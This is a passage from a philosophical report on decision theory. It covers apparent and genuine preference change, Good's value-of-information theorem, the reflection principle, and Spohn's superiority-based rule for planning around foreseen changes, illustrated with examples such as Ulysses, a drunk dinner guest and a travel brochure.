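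If we try to repair generalized conditioning by preferring the revision that gives new desirabilities to the fewest options, we can end up reversing more preferences than necessary. Suppose an agent ranks four options A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and then comes to prefer C to A. Moving A to the bottom counts as a minimal change because only A gets a new desirability, but it reverses A's ranking relative to B, C and D. Moving A to just below C also produces the new preference and reverses only two comparisons. Grüne-Yanoff takes this as a case in which a natural measure on desirabilities leads to the wrong revision.

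These criticisms concern how an agent should restore consistency after a change, whether the change was apparent or genuine in a wider frame, but they also suggest where to look for evidence. Grüne-Yanoff notes that if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, someone who turns against one may have a reason to turn against the other, and conservatism then no longer favours keeping her old ranking of the Bangladeshi restaurant above the Chinese one.

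Hidden information should affect every choice it is relevant to. If the diner avoids mushrooms because she doubts that the restaurant's refrigerator works, she should also avoid the fish and should be happy to eat mushrooms elsewhere. If she is bored with mushrooms, she should want the fish as much as ever and avoid mushrooms everywhere. We could invent more hidden variables to explain an exception, but each would have to fit her attitudes to still more dishes.

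### Changes of attention

Some changes involve neither new information nor a new view of what matters. Dietrich and List suggest that a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options are salient to them. Someone who has had gallstones may choose food for its healthiness and no longer care how rich it tastes, without having learned anything about the food.

In their example, a person chooses between cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. She ranks these combinations, from best to worst, as both, only healthy, only sweet, and neither. When both properties are salient, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet, unhealthy one. When only sweetness is salient, she prefers the sweet one. Her ranking of the combinations, which they call her weighing relation, stays the same. *A model of non-informational preference change* develops a similar idea and represents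 options as points in a space of many dimensions, only some of which influence the agent at a time.

Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that this yields fundamental change, because the preferences between cakes derive from a weighing relation that is itself much like a preference. They also doubt that the weighing relation is always stable. If a student ranks a course with a lot of mathematics below one with no salient properties, no change in salience can make her choose physics for its mathematics. Yet they see no principle of rationality, and no likely law of psychology, that would prevent her from coming to do so.

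Spohn's distinction does not easily accommodate changes in attention. An agent's frame can include both health and sweetness, and she may know everything about both, yet her utilities can still change from one afternoon to the next. Under the distinction, this change is genuine by elimination. But if she later says that she "forgot about" her health when she saw the cake, she does not mean that she had stopped valuing it. Salience can explain a temporary lapse without a change of belief or a lasting change of values.

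### Marks for telling the kinds apart

The hidden-variable construction shows that we cannot tell a genuine change of taste from an apparent one by comparing only the agent's utilities before and after. We also need to know how the change came about and what else changed with it.

One useful sign that a change of taste reflects new information is that it responds to evidence. If the diner changed her mind because of the warning about the refrigerator, a reliable report that the refrigerator was working should make her want the dish again. The report should make no difference to a diner who is tired of mushrooms. This test isn't sufficient by itself, because the man who lost interest in parties after news of a bereavement might regain it if the news turned out to be false, even though the news was never a reason to value parties less. We therefore also have to ask whether the evidence gave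 the agent a reason to change her valuation, given the other things she already cared about.

Another way to test whether new information explains a change of taste is to ask if the agent could foresee its direction. Learning cannot produce a predictable drift, so a man who is sure he will lose his taste for sailing is expecting something else, such as forgetting or a change in what he values.

An unpredictable change may still be genuine. In a model that Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod published in 1984, an agent's preferences change when an action turns out better or worse than she expected. If her expectations are correct on average, she cannot predict whether the next surprise will be pleasant, but the surprise changes what she wants as well as what she believes.

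Hunger changes the value of "eating now" without changing the utility of a meal at a particular time, so it only seems to break the rule about foreseeable changes. A woman who has just had breakfast knows that food will be worth more to her by one o'clock. She is not waiting for any evidence, and nobody would say that her values change every morning. "Eating now" simply refers to different events at different times. Suppose a meal is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and 1 when she is full. At nine o'clock she values eating immediately at 1, but if she is sure that she will be hungry by one o'clock, she already values lunch at that time at 10. When one o'clock comes, she still values it at 10.

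Before we apply the mark of foreseeability, we should specify the date and the agent's bodily state and ask the agent about the same event each time. The same precaution applies to sleep, thirst and warmth, but it won't explain away every desire that comes and goes. Spohn mentions a strong desire to eat that comes from some half-conscious frustration and, unlike hunger, doesn't go away with eating. A variable for an empty stomach would not account for that desire.

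Craving is harder to classify, because the accumulated effect of past use is also a bodily state. We could ask a smoker on Monday how much she will want a cigarette on Saturday if she has gone two days without one. If she gives the same answer on Saturday, after two days without, her craving has behaved like hunger. But suppose that on Monday she knew how Saturday would feel and ranked holding out above smoking, and on Saturday she ranks smoking higher. Neither the date nor the nicotine explains that reversal, because her Monday ranking already took both into account.

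## Choosing when an apparent change is foreseen

An agent who foresees a change in her utilities has to decide whether to wait for it, prevent it or act before it comes. If the change is only apparent, the right choice depends on what causes it.

Suppose the diner can order now or wait for the food inspector's report, and waiting itself would not make her worse off. The dish is worth 7 to her now and the soup 4. A certificate, which has probability 2/3, would raise the dish's value to 10, and a warning would lower it to 1. If she waits, she will order the dish after a certificate and the soup after a warning, so waiting is worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 4 = 8, compared with 7 for ordering now.

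Now suppose she mistakes the coming change for a corruption of her taste. Her model contains only the two dishes, so she can see that the mushrooms will soon be worth either 10 or 1 to her, but not why. She distrusts both figures and keeps valuing the mushrooms at 7. She still expects to order the soup if her liking for mushrooms falls, so she values waiting at 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 4 = 6. She orders the mushrooms now to protect a preference she thinks she is about to lose, and so gives up 1 in expected utility.

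She loses just as much if she makes the opposite mistake. Suppose no inspector is coming, but her mood this evening will either make her certain that the mushrooms are fresh or lower her confidence to 70%. The odds are the same as before, and her mood doesn't depend on whether the mushrooms are actually fresh. Waiting is then worth 6, because a dish she orders in a confident mood is still only 90% likely to be fresh. If she treats her mood as information, she will value waiting at 8, and she will lose 1 by waiting.

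### Why free information is never worth refusing

The advantage of waiting for the report is an instance of a theorem that I. J. Good proved in a short note in 1967. Let e range over the possible results of an observation, and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of act a after result e. Then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a \mid e)$$

The left side is the value of looking first and the right side is the value of choosing now. Brian Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that they differ only in the order of two operations, averaging over results and picking the best act. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result, including the same act every time, while someone who chooses now must pick a single act for all results.

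Looking first is strictly better for the diner if some result would change her choice. If a warning would still leave her 85% sure the mushrooms were fresh, the dish would be worth 5.5 and she would order it anyway, so the report would be worth nothing to her. If she could find out for certain whether they were fresh, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

Others saw this before Good. Skyrms describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

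The theorem concerns free information. The diner should pay up to 1 for the inspector's report. Some costs also depend on what one finds out. Spohn imagines a diagnosis that may reveal either a curable disease or a fatal one. If the patient learns that his disease is fatal, he will spend the rest of his life in a darker mood than if he hadn't known. This cost comes from knowing about the disease and is separate from the harm of having it. A patient can refuse such a test without contradicting Good's theorem, because the test isn't free.

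### What the theorem assumes

The observation must not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry.

The agent must also expect to use the information properly. In another of Skyrms's examples, a prisoner believes that his captor, Khan, is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him conclude the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner has good reason to decide before the experiment, and so does a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions but then always picks the worst act.

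A third assumption is that the agent's choice is not evidence about the state of the world. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the person would take it alone, and has otherwise left it empty. Some theorists hold that an act is good to the extent that it is good news, and so recommend taking only the opaque box. Suppose the predictor offers a free look inside and remains just as accurate for people who accept. Skyrms argues that a follower of this theory will refuse, because he knows that after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

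The choice to look can also matter in games, where other players may respond to it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that more information can lower a player's expected utility when actions alter the relative probabilities of the states. None of this affects the diner, whose order gives her no evidence about the mushrooms.

The standard model also gives the agent precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents whose beliefs are imprecise, given the plausible decision theories now available for them. An example (worked here) shows how it can fail. A fair coin has landed out of sight, and a bet on heads wins 3 or loses 1, so its expected utility is 1. The agent has no idea how likely it is to be raining in Lima, and her probabilities for rain range from 0 to 1. A friend who knows both facts offers to tell her, for free,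 whether "heads" and "rain in Lima" have the same truth value. Whatever the friend answers, the agent's probabilities for heads will then also range from 0 to 1. If she judges acts by their worst expected utility, she will value the bet at −1 and decline it, although she valued it at 1 before hearing the answer.

She would lose nothing if she could arrange now to bet regardless of the message. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that information cannot have negative value under this cautious rule as long as policies that ignore the signal are available.

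Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, go further and argue that Good's theorem may be false as general advice. They recommend making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when looking is a way to do this. Their advice fits the diner well, because she wants to order the dish if the mushrooms are fresh and the soup if they are not, and the report brings her closer to that than ordering now would.

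### When to trust tomorrow's opinion

Good's proof assumes that the agent will conditionalize on a definite piece of evidence, but Skyrms shows that it needs much less. The process that changes her beliefs may be a black box, such as a period of hard thinking, provided that she regards it as a source of knowledge. He expresses this attitude by van Fraassen's reflection principle, where $P_0$ stands for her present probabilities and $P_1$ for her final ones:

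$$P_0(h \mid P_1(h) = p) = p$$

The principle implies that her present probability is the average of the probabilities she expects to have later, but the averaging condition alone is weaker. Suppose a gambler thinks tonight that a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads tomorrow, and expects to wake up convinced at random of either heads or tails, with equal chance. He meets the condition because his expected probability for heads is one half, even though his convictions will have nothing to do with the coin.

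*Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) argues in the other direction, starting from the idea that learning should not foreseeably lead to harmful decisions and deriving a version of the averaging condition for finite cases. So the value of information and a match between present and expected opinion support each other.

The Reflection principle fails when an agent expects her opinions to get worse. Van Fraassen (1995) observes that his critics' examples mostly resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would not be himself when he heard the Sirens. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects six kinds of counterexample. In one, a person is about to take a drug that will make her 99% sure that she can fly by flapping her arms. If she followed Reflection, she would already be 99% sure of it. In another, an agnostic considers a doctoral programme whose teachers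 would probably turn him into a believer, though his enrolment would not be evidence that God exists.

Briggs concludes that a person should follow the reflection principle only if she is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. This qualified principle follows from the laws of probability, given a few idealizations such as perfect knowledge of one's own present probabilities. Someone nearly certain of updating well should come close to following the original principle.

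A well-known argument holds that anyone who violates reflection will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. An example in Briggs, taken from William Talbott, shows why this is less damning than it sounds. A woman is eating spaghetti and knows that she will forget this. She will remember only that she has spaghetti one evening in ten. At dinner she considers £1 a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if she is eating spaghetti tonight, and later she will consider 10p a fair price to sell it for (prices calculated here). She is certain to lose 90p. Briggs holds that such a loss reveals self-doubt, not incoherence. That seems right, since to avoid the loss by doubting the plate in front of her, the woman would have to believe something she can see is false.

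Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, adds a principle for changes like this one. When someone's later opinion is worse than her earlier one, the later opinion should defer to the earlier:

$$P_1(h \mid P_0(h) = p) = p$$

Suppose the diner who forgot the lunchtime warning finds a note that evening, in her own handwriting, that puts the probability of fresh mushrooms at 70%. If she trusts the opinion she held at lunch, she should return to 70% and order the soup, even though she no longer knows her reason for it.

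The agent again judges for herself which opinion is superior. Spohn thinks every change of opinion is either for the better or for the worse, because opinions are judged by one standard, truth. On his view, an agent who learns one thing and forgets another has undergone two changes, and he admits he has no general account of how to combine them.

### The dinner party

An agent who expects to lose information needs to take precautions. Spohn's main example in *Strategic Rationality* is a dinner in the countryside. He can drive there or take a cab. The wine will be good, and he expects to get considerably drunk. By the end of the evening, he will think that the police certainly won't stop him and that he is no more likely than usual to have an accident.

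Going by cab both ways has an expected utility of −40. If he takes his own car, he can either leave it there and return by cab, which he puts at −30, or drive home. He now puts driving home at −50, but when he is drunk it will seem worth −5.

He uses his later assessment only to predict what he will do. If he relied on it to choose, he would compare −5 with −40 and take the car. But if he takes the car, he will drive home, which he at present values at −50, so he should order a cab now. Driving there and returning by cab would be better, at −30, but he does not expect to carry out that plan. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts her later choices and picks the best plan that she will actually follow. He should also be willing to give up as much as 10 units of utility for a host who will reliably take his keys, since this would make the −30 plan available.

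A model that lists only the ways of getting home would show his utility for driving rising from −50 to −5 during the evening. A model that also includes the possible outcomes of the drive explains the rise without any change in his values. Suppose a trouble-free drive is worth −5 and an accident or arrest would lower his utility by a further 450 (our numbers). While sober, he gives such trouble a probability of 10%, so driving is worth −5 − 0.1 × 450 = −50. Once drunk, he gives it a probability of zero, so driving is worth −5.

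This also shows that he can reach the right decision by ordinary expected utility. He treats his later opinion as a fact about the world that helps determine who will be driving the car. He does not need to adopt that opinion or average it with his present one.

### The medical test and the forgotten train

Spohn argued in 2009 that the usual models, which are trees of decision situations, are not always enough to determine whether an agent should welcome or resist a foreseen change. His argument rests on two stories that he says have the same tree but require opposite choices.

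In the first story, a patient thinks there is a 50% chance that he has a serious disease. Treatment is worth 2 if he has the disease and −2 if he does not, because of its side effects. Going without treatment is worth −10 if he has the disease and 2 if he does not. Treatment therefore has an expected utility of 0, and no treatment has an expected utility of −4. He should obviously take a test of negligible cost that has a 25% chance of showing that he is ill, a 25% chance of showing that he is well, and a 50% chance of showing nothing.

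In the second story, the traveller may forget one of his train's two possible departure times. As before, going late is worth −10 to him if the train leaves at 8 and 2 if it leaves at 11. Going early is worth 2 if it leaves at 8 and −2 if it leaves at 11, because he would then wait three hours. If he relies on his memory, his chances of waking up convinced of each time are the same as the patient's chances of becoming certain of each diagnosis, and otherwise he stays unsure. Obviously he should write both times down tonight.

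If the two stories really had the same tree, no rule based only on the tree could give the right answer in both. Spohn concludes that the trees lack the agent's judgement of whether she is moving to a superior or an inferior situation.

But the stories as Spohn tells them do not seem to share a tree. His model specifies the probability of each later opinion together with each possible truth. The patient can become certain that he is ill only if he is ill. Spohn gives the traveller the same joint probabilities, which would mean that he forgets a departure time only if it is the wrong one. Nothing in the story suggests this, and it is more natural to assume that what he forgets is independent of when the train leaves. In the table (worked here), the "first possibility" is that the patient is ill in one story and that the train leaves at 8 in the other.

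| Later opinion | Payoff of the resulting choice | Probability with the test | Probability with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of the first possibility, rightly | 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Sure of the first possibility, wrongly | −2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Sure of the second possibility, rightly | 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Sure of the second possibility, wrongly | −10 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Unsure, and the first is true | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
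| Unsure, and the second is true | −2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Taking the test has an expected utility of +1 and forgetting has −1, while refusing the test or writing down the times leaves the agent at 0. He therefore maximises his present expected utility by taking the test and using the notepad. These are the right choices, and he needs no separate judgement about which situation is superior. For the same reason, waiting was worth 8 to the diner when her later confidence depended on the state of the mushrooms and 6 when it did not.

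For Spohn's numbers to be right, the traveller would have to believe that only the false time would ever fade from his memory. Waking up convinced of 11 would then be excellent evidence that the train left at 11, so he should leave the notepad in the drawer, and his forgetting would be worth +1, like the test.

The traveller satisfies the averaging condition, which Spohn treated in 2009 as equivalent to reflection. But if his memory is independent of the timetable, he violates reflection, because his present probability for 8 o'clock, conditional on his later being certain of it, is still 1/2, not 1.

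Spohn (2023) explains that averaging can hold while reflection fails, because averaging implies reflection only if it also applies to propositions about the agent's own opinions. Take the proposition that the train leaves at 8 and that the traveller will be certain of this in the morning. Tonight he gives it probability 1/8. In the morning, assuming he knows his own mind, he will give it probability 1 if he is certain of 8 o'clock and 0 otherwise, so the average of his possible morning probabilities is 1/4. A test limited to propositions about trains and timetables misses this discrepancy.

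### How far present beliefs can settle the matter

Spohn anticipated a reply of this kind. He grants that a finer model might distinguish the two stories in a plausible way, but he expects that someone could then construct a more sophisticated pair with the same problem. He thinks such disputes can hardly be settled, and he would like to rule them out with an invariance principle he defends elsewhere.

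The reply above does not need a finer model, however. Spohn's own tree already has a place for the joint probabilities, and the stories require different numbers there. It is also hard to see how a new pair could succeed as long as only beliefs change. Let δ be a decision situation the agent may reach, $c_\delta$ what she would choose in it, and z the facts that matter to her. If the change has no other effects, the value of letting it happen is

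$$\sum_{\delta, z} P(\delta, z)\,U^*(c_\delta, z)$$

where P and U\* are her present probabilities and her utilities in the wider frame. Two stories that agree on all of these must give the change the same value. If we still felt that she should welcome it in one story and resist it in the other, we would have to find something else she cared about, such as a dislike of losing her memory, and the utilities would then differ.

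The formula also covers the combined changes that Spohn's reflection principles leave open. Suppose that in the morning the traveller will hear a station announcement that is right 80% of the time (worked here). If he remembers both times, he will follow it, which is worth 0.4 to him on average. If he is already convinced of one time, he will ignore it. Writing down the times is now worth 0.4, and relying on his memory is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−4) = −0.8. Forgetting now does him more harm, because it may also prevent him from learning. He can work this out tonight without deciding whether tomorrow's opinion is superior overall.

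An agent's present beliefs are a poor guide when a bad change produced them. Suppose the dinner guest took his car after all and is now drunk. At midnight, his host offers him coffee and an hour's rest, after which he will see the danger of driving clearly and go home by cab. For now, he is certain that there is no danger, so he values driving at −5 and the cab at −30. Since the coffee would lead him to take the cab, he values it at −30 too and refuses it. He applies the formula correctly, but it relies on his drunken beliefs and so leads him to refuse the coffee that would correct them.

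Spohn's notion of superiority could help here, because a drunk man may still recognize that he would judge better after the coffee. But if he recognizes this and knows that his clearer self will put the danger at 10%, then by reflection he should put it at 10% now, which makes driving worth −50 to him already. His current probabilities therefore conflict with his judgement of superiority, and he has to revise one of them. If an agent's attitudes are coherent, her probabilities for the facts given a later opinion already take into account her judgement that the opinion is better informed.

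The calculation also needs probabilities for the possibilities in the wider frame. A diner who has never considered that mushrooms can spoil has no probabilities for their freshness, so she cannot ask whether her later opinions will track it. The calculation also needs a single utility function for the wider frame. If the diner might simply have stopped liking mushrooms by the evening, she can use her beliefs to estimate how likely that is, but not to decide whether to judge the evening's meal by her current tastes or by those she will have when she eats it.

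## Choosing when a genuine change is foreseen

The dinner guest and the forgetful traveller could plan ahead by asking how likely their later opinions were to be true. This question doesn't help an agent who expects to want different things, because she can acquire a new desire without being wrong about anything. She can use her beliefs to predict what she will want and do, but she still has to decide whether to judge those later choices by her present utilities or by the ones she will have then.

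### Ulysses and three ways of planning

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses must sail past the Sirens, whose song makes sailors steer for their island and die there. He wants to hear the song, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Suppose the song changes only what he wants, and he knows throughout that landing means death. He first chooses whether to be tied up. If he stays untied, he chooses again during the song whether to sail past or land. The table gives the utilities we assume he has before and during the song.

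| Outcome | Utility before the song | Utility during the song |
|---|---|---|
| He is tied up and sails past | 8 | 0 |
| He is untied and sails past | 10 | 2 |
| He is untied and lands | 0 | 10 |

A naive planner picks the plan he likes best now and assumes that he will carry it out. A naive Ulysses would stay untied, intending to sail past. Once he heard the song he would land, which has a utility of 0 under the utility function he had when he planned.

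A sophisticated planner works backwards from the last choice. An untied Ulysses will land, because during the song he values landing at 10 and sailing past at 2. Staying untied is therefore worth 0 to him now, while being tied up is worth 8, so he should have himself tied up. Robert Strotz called this procedure consistent planning in a paper of 1955–56. He listed precommitment, such as tying oneself to a mast, as a separate strategy. Spohn regards it as a special case of consistent planning, since someone who precommits chooses a situation in which he can no longer do what he would regret.

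In 1976, Peter Hammond extended the approach to agents with any preferences at each point of choice. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari had already treated the successive selves as players in a game who look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no self would gain by departing alone. *From time-inconsistency to time-consistency for optimal stopping problems* (2024) uses such an equilibrium to model how *sophisticated* agents decide how long to let a process run. In that model, naive and sophisticated agents act alike when only one real decision remains. They can differ only earlier, when a later self still has a choice to make, as is the case for Ulysses before he hears the song.

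A resolute planner adopts the plan that is best by his present utilities and carries it out, even though he will later prefer to do something else. Ulysses would stay untied and sail past. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Part of its appeal is that both of Ulysses' selves prefer its outcome to that of sophisticated planning, in which he sails past tied up. In the table, he prefers sailing past untied by 10 to 8 before the song and by 2 to 0 during it.

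Resolute choice is hard to justify during the song, when an untied Ulysses can get 10 by landing and has no obvious reason to settle for 2. Spohn points out that resolute choice makes no sense if we treat the selves as independent players, since one player in a game cannot decide for another. It requires the selves to be stages of one person, whose earlier decision can bind the later stages.

Whether a person can keep such a resolution is a separate question from whether keeping it is rational. If Ulysses thinks that his resolve will hold with probability p, staying untied is worth 10p, so he should do it if p is above 0.8 (worked here). A sophisticated planner can accept this calculation, because it treats the strength of his resolve as a fact about his later behaviour. The planner and McClennen disagree about whether the man who sails past is acting rationally.

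In 1999, Spohn thought it beyond dispute that an agent should consider only plans that her later selves will regard as optimal when the time comes. By 2009 he found McClennen's case for resolute choice convincing, and thought that each rule was reasonable in some situations. But he could find nothing in the usual decision trees to show which rule fits which situation.

### The brochure and the street hawkers

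Spohn illustrates the gap with two stories. In one, he is looking at a beautifully made travel brochure late in the evening, and one of the trips seems well worth its €3,000 price. He can't book until the morning. He can commit himself now to going straight to the agency, by building up his determination and refusing to entertain doubts, or he can sleep on it and see whether he is still excited, which he is not sure he will be. Many people would mistrust such seductive brochures and sleep on it.

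In the other story, he is about to walk down a picturesque street in a foreign city where hawkers sell cheap, ornate goods. He thinks the goods are not worth the €20 the hawkers ask, or even the €5 he might bargain them down to. He can ignore the hawkers, or he can listen and risk being talked into wanting something. Ignoring them seems reasonable here. Spohn claims only that a sensible person could want to treat the two stories differently, not that either has an objectively right answer.

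The two stories have the same decision tree. The option he prefers at the start has utility 1 and the other has utility 0. He initially prefers to buy in the brochure story and not to buy in the hawker story. If he protects his preference, by committing himself or closing his mind, he will act on it. If he exposes it, by sleeping on it or listening, the two utilities are equally likely to stay the same or to swap.

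None of the three ways of planning recommends sleeping on it (worked here). The naive planner assumes that he will act on his present preference whatever happens, so he values protecting it and exposing it equally, at 1. The resolute planner also values both at 1, because he can expose his preference and still do what he decided at the start. The sophisticated planner predicts that he will act on the reversed preference if he acquires it, an outcome worth 0 by his present utilities. For him, exposing his preference is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so he prefers committing himself to the trip as strongly as he prefers ignoring the hawkers.

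Letting each later self value his own choice does no better. Each later self gets what he prefers, so both options are worth 1 in both stories. Any rule that uses only the utilities and probabilities in the tree must give the same answer for both.

### Why truth does not help

The joint probabilities of later opinions and actual facts distinguished the cases in Spohn's other pair of stories, about the medical test and the forgotten train, which had seemed to pose the same problem. We can check whether a similar method would work here.

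It would if the traveller were worried about the accuracy of the brochure. Perhaps the photographs make the hotel look better than it is, and by morning he will have a more realistic idea of it. His excitement then rests partly on a belief about the hotel, and any change in that excitement is apparent. He could estimate how often his morning opinion of such hotels turns out to be right and use his present beliefs alone to calculate the value of waiting.

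But Spohn stipulates that the traveller's information stays the same and only the attraction of the trip changes, so there is no further fact that could make his morning preference right or wrong. He could be right or wrong if he woke up convinced that the train is at 8 o'clock, but if he wakes up no longer wanting to see the Norwegian fjords, we cannot divide that outcome into cases where he is right and cases where he is wrong.

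Opinions can also be judged by whether they are true, but there may be no common standard for judging desires. A woman who loved dancing at twenty and loves gardening at sixty need not think either taste is better.

Someone who believes that some desires are objectively better than others will disagree. Spohn notes that moral philosophers have long tried to rank desires as more or less valuable, perfect or morally acceptable, and that anyone with such a ranking has a natural criterion for which changes to welcome. If there were facts about which desires are better, an agent could assign probabilities to them and ask whether her later desires would match them better. Spohn suspects that reason can assess changes in intrinsic preferences, but his decision theory doesn't depend on settling that dispute. He takes as given which changes a person regards as improvements and works out what she should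 do about them.

### The rule of 1999

Spohn's rule adds this judgement to the tree as a relation of superiority. The agent considers the decision situations she might reach, including unlikely ones, and judges which give her a better point of view to decide from. The relation is transitive, no situation is superior to itself, and two situations can be left unranked.

The agent then predicts what she will do in each later situation, as a sophisticated planner would. Her views about which of her selves is superior don't change these predictions, because a later self acts on its own preferences even if an earlier self considers it inferior.

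Next, she finds the point of view from which to assess each predicted choice, which Spohn calls the positive counterpart of the later situation. It is the situation she would have reached if she had undergone all the favourable changes open to her and none of the unfavourable ones. This is her unchanged present situation if she has only got worse, and the later situation itself if she has only got better. A change can also be mixed. For example, good wine may make a dinner guest better company but also careless about risks, and in the positive counterpart the guest is better company without being careless.

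The restriction to changes that are open to her matters because almost everyone can imagine a wiser or more saintly version of herself, and Spohn does not want an agent's choice of a holiday, for example, to depend on the preferences of someone she has no prospect of becoming.

An opportunity for improvement may have several possible results. The positive counterpart is then a mixture of the situations it might have led to, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that act a leads to situation $\delta_i$ with probability $p_i$, and that she will do $s_i$ there. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the situations in the mixture for $\delta_i$, with probabilities $p_{ij}$. The value of a is

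$$EU_0(a) = \sum_i p_i \sum_j p_{ij}\,EU_{ij}(s_i)$$

The inner sum reassesses what she will do from the better points of view. She should choose the act with the highest value.

### The rule applied

The following calculations are this report's own and apply the rule to Spohn's two stories. Suppose the traveller regards being persuaded by the hawkers as a change for the worse. The positive counterpart of his persuaded self is then his unpersuaded self. If he closes his mind, he will buy nothing, which is worth 1. If he listens, he is equally likely to buy nothing or to buy something, which his unpersuaded self values at 0. Listening is therefore worth 0.5, so he should close his mind as long as the effort lowers his utility by less than 0.5.

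In the brochure story, he regards his morning point of view as superior to his present one. If he sleeps on it, his morning self is its own positive counterpart. That self will book the trip or stay at home, whichever he values at 1, so sleeping on it is worth 1. If he commits to the trip tonight, he gives up an available improvement, so the positive counterpart of his committed self is an even mixture of the two morning selves he might have become. One of them values the trip at 1 and the other at 0, so committing is worth 0.5 and he should sleep on it.

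If he thinks neither point of view is superior, every self is its own positive counterpart. Both options are then worth 1, and he may choose either. The rule thus gives three different recommendations for the same tree of utilities, depending on how he ranks the selves.

Not everyone needs to rank the two points of view as Spohn does. A cautious man who has learned that he is rarely excited, and that his excitements are usually the best thing about him, may regard the sober morning as the worse point of view. In the brochure case, committing himself is then worth 1 and sleeping on it 0.5, as in the hawkers case.

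Incomparable changes don't always leave the agent indifferent. The woman choosing between a year in town and a year in the country, before settling permanently, used each later self's own utilities to value that self's life. The rule recommends this if she regards a love of country life as neither better nor worse than her present taste. A year in town came to 9.9 and a year in the country to 9.5, so she preferred the year in town.

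If she regards the change as a decline, she has to reassess settling in the country, which she now values at 4. A year in town is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, and a year in the country is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The advantage of staying in town grows from 0.4 to 2.4.

If she regards the change as an improvement, the recommendation reverses. A year in the country is still worth 9.5, since she will have given her taste the chance to improve. But if she spends the year in town and her taste stays the same, she has missed an even chance of improving it. She must then value settling in town by an equal mixture of both tastes, which gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. The value of the year in town falls to 0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.75, so she should go to the country.

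Ulysses regards the effect of the song as a change for the worse, so under this rule, as under sophisticated planning, he should have himself tied up. Spohn thinks that Strotz's theory in effect covers only unfavourable changes. When a change is favourable, sophisticated planning goes wrong because the agent judges their improved self by the standards of their earlier, worse self.

### Which changes people welcome

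People's judgements about superiority are partly systematic. Spohn finds a general tendency to welcome more cultivated tastes and activities and to regard a return to cruder ones as a decline, but people also tire of refinement and want to go back to their roots. He thinks the sober attitude to changes that come with age is to regard them as neither good nor bad, though he knows many people fight them.

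Another of his criteria concerns autonomy. People tend to resent a change that someone else forces on them, accept one that happens naturally, and welcome one that they started themselves or at least could have stopped. Spohn cites advertisers, who try to keep people from noticing how advertising changes their preferences, which they wouldn't need to do if people welcomed such changes.

This criterion helps explain how the traveller responds to the hawkers and the brochure. The hawkers in the street have yet to influence him, so he protects the preference he has. The brochure has already influenced him by the time the decision tree begins, and sleeping on it gives the effect time to wear off. He can therefore treat the two cases differently on the same principle, that he should mistrust desires sellers have produced.

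Adding earlier stages to the tree would show that he didn't want the trip before he opened the brochure, but superiority would still be necessary. A student who takes a music course also starts without a taste for string quartets, meets someone paid to produce that taste, and may lose it if she stops listening. Her sequence of utilities is the same as his, but she could reasonably regard the taste as an improvement and take steps to keep it.

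Addiction shows how much people's judgements can vary. Spohn complains that when economists model an addict who plans ahead, they nearly always treat the more addicted state as the worse one. He knows of one exception, Roger McCain, who in 1979 also discussed positive addictions, such as those to classical music and good wine. Spohn finds even the division into positive and negative addictions too coarse. A devotion to work may give someone lasting satisfaction, and then at some point narrow her personality and make her suffer. A model should be able to represent someone who welcomes the early stages of a dependence and dreads the later ones. Spohn's rule can do this because it ranks each situation separately.

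### From ranking situations to ranking changes

Spohn did not regard the 1999 rule as final. In the 2009 paper he called a positive treatment of the subject "a very demanding and involved and as yet untold story". He returned to the subject in *Reflective choice* (Spohn 2025, *Theory and Decision*), which proposes a decision rule of the same name.

The basic idea is unchanged, and the theory still covers changes of both belief and utility. Spohn again argues that neither ordinary maximizing nor sophisticated choice responds adequately to such changes in general. The agent also needs a subjective, second-order assessment, and reflective choice specifies how this assessment should affect what she does. In a research project application, Spohn calls the step from considering one's actions to considering one's possible decision situations a "reflexive ascent".

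Spohn's description of what the agent assesses has changed. In 1999 he took the superiority of one situation over another as basic and defined favourable changes in terms of it. He wondered whether the order should be reversed and said that he had no clear answer. In 2025 the agent assesses the "greater or lesser favorability of the envisaged changes".

There is a good reason to start from changes, whether or not it was Spohn's. Suppose the traveller sleeps on it and still wants the trip in the morning. He then has the same options, beliefs and utilities as a man who committed himself the night before. If a decision situation consists only of these, the two men are in the same situation, so neither man's situation can be superior to the other's. Yet the traveller seems to have a better basis for his decision, because his desire has survived a test. An assessment of changes can directly consider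 how he arrived at his preference, whereas a ranking of situations can do so only if each situation includes its history.

The same goes for autonomy. Two people may end up with the same love of opera, one through years of curiosity and the other through hypnosis. Someone who cares about autonomy will welcome the first change but not the second.

### Whether superiority only restates the verdict

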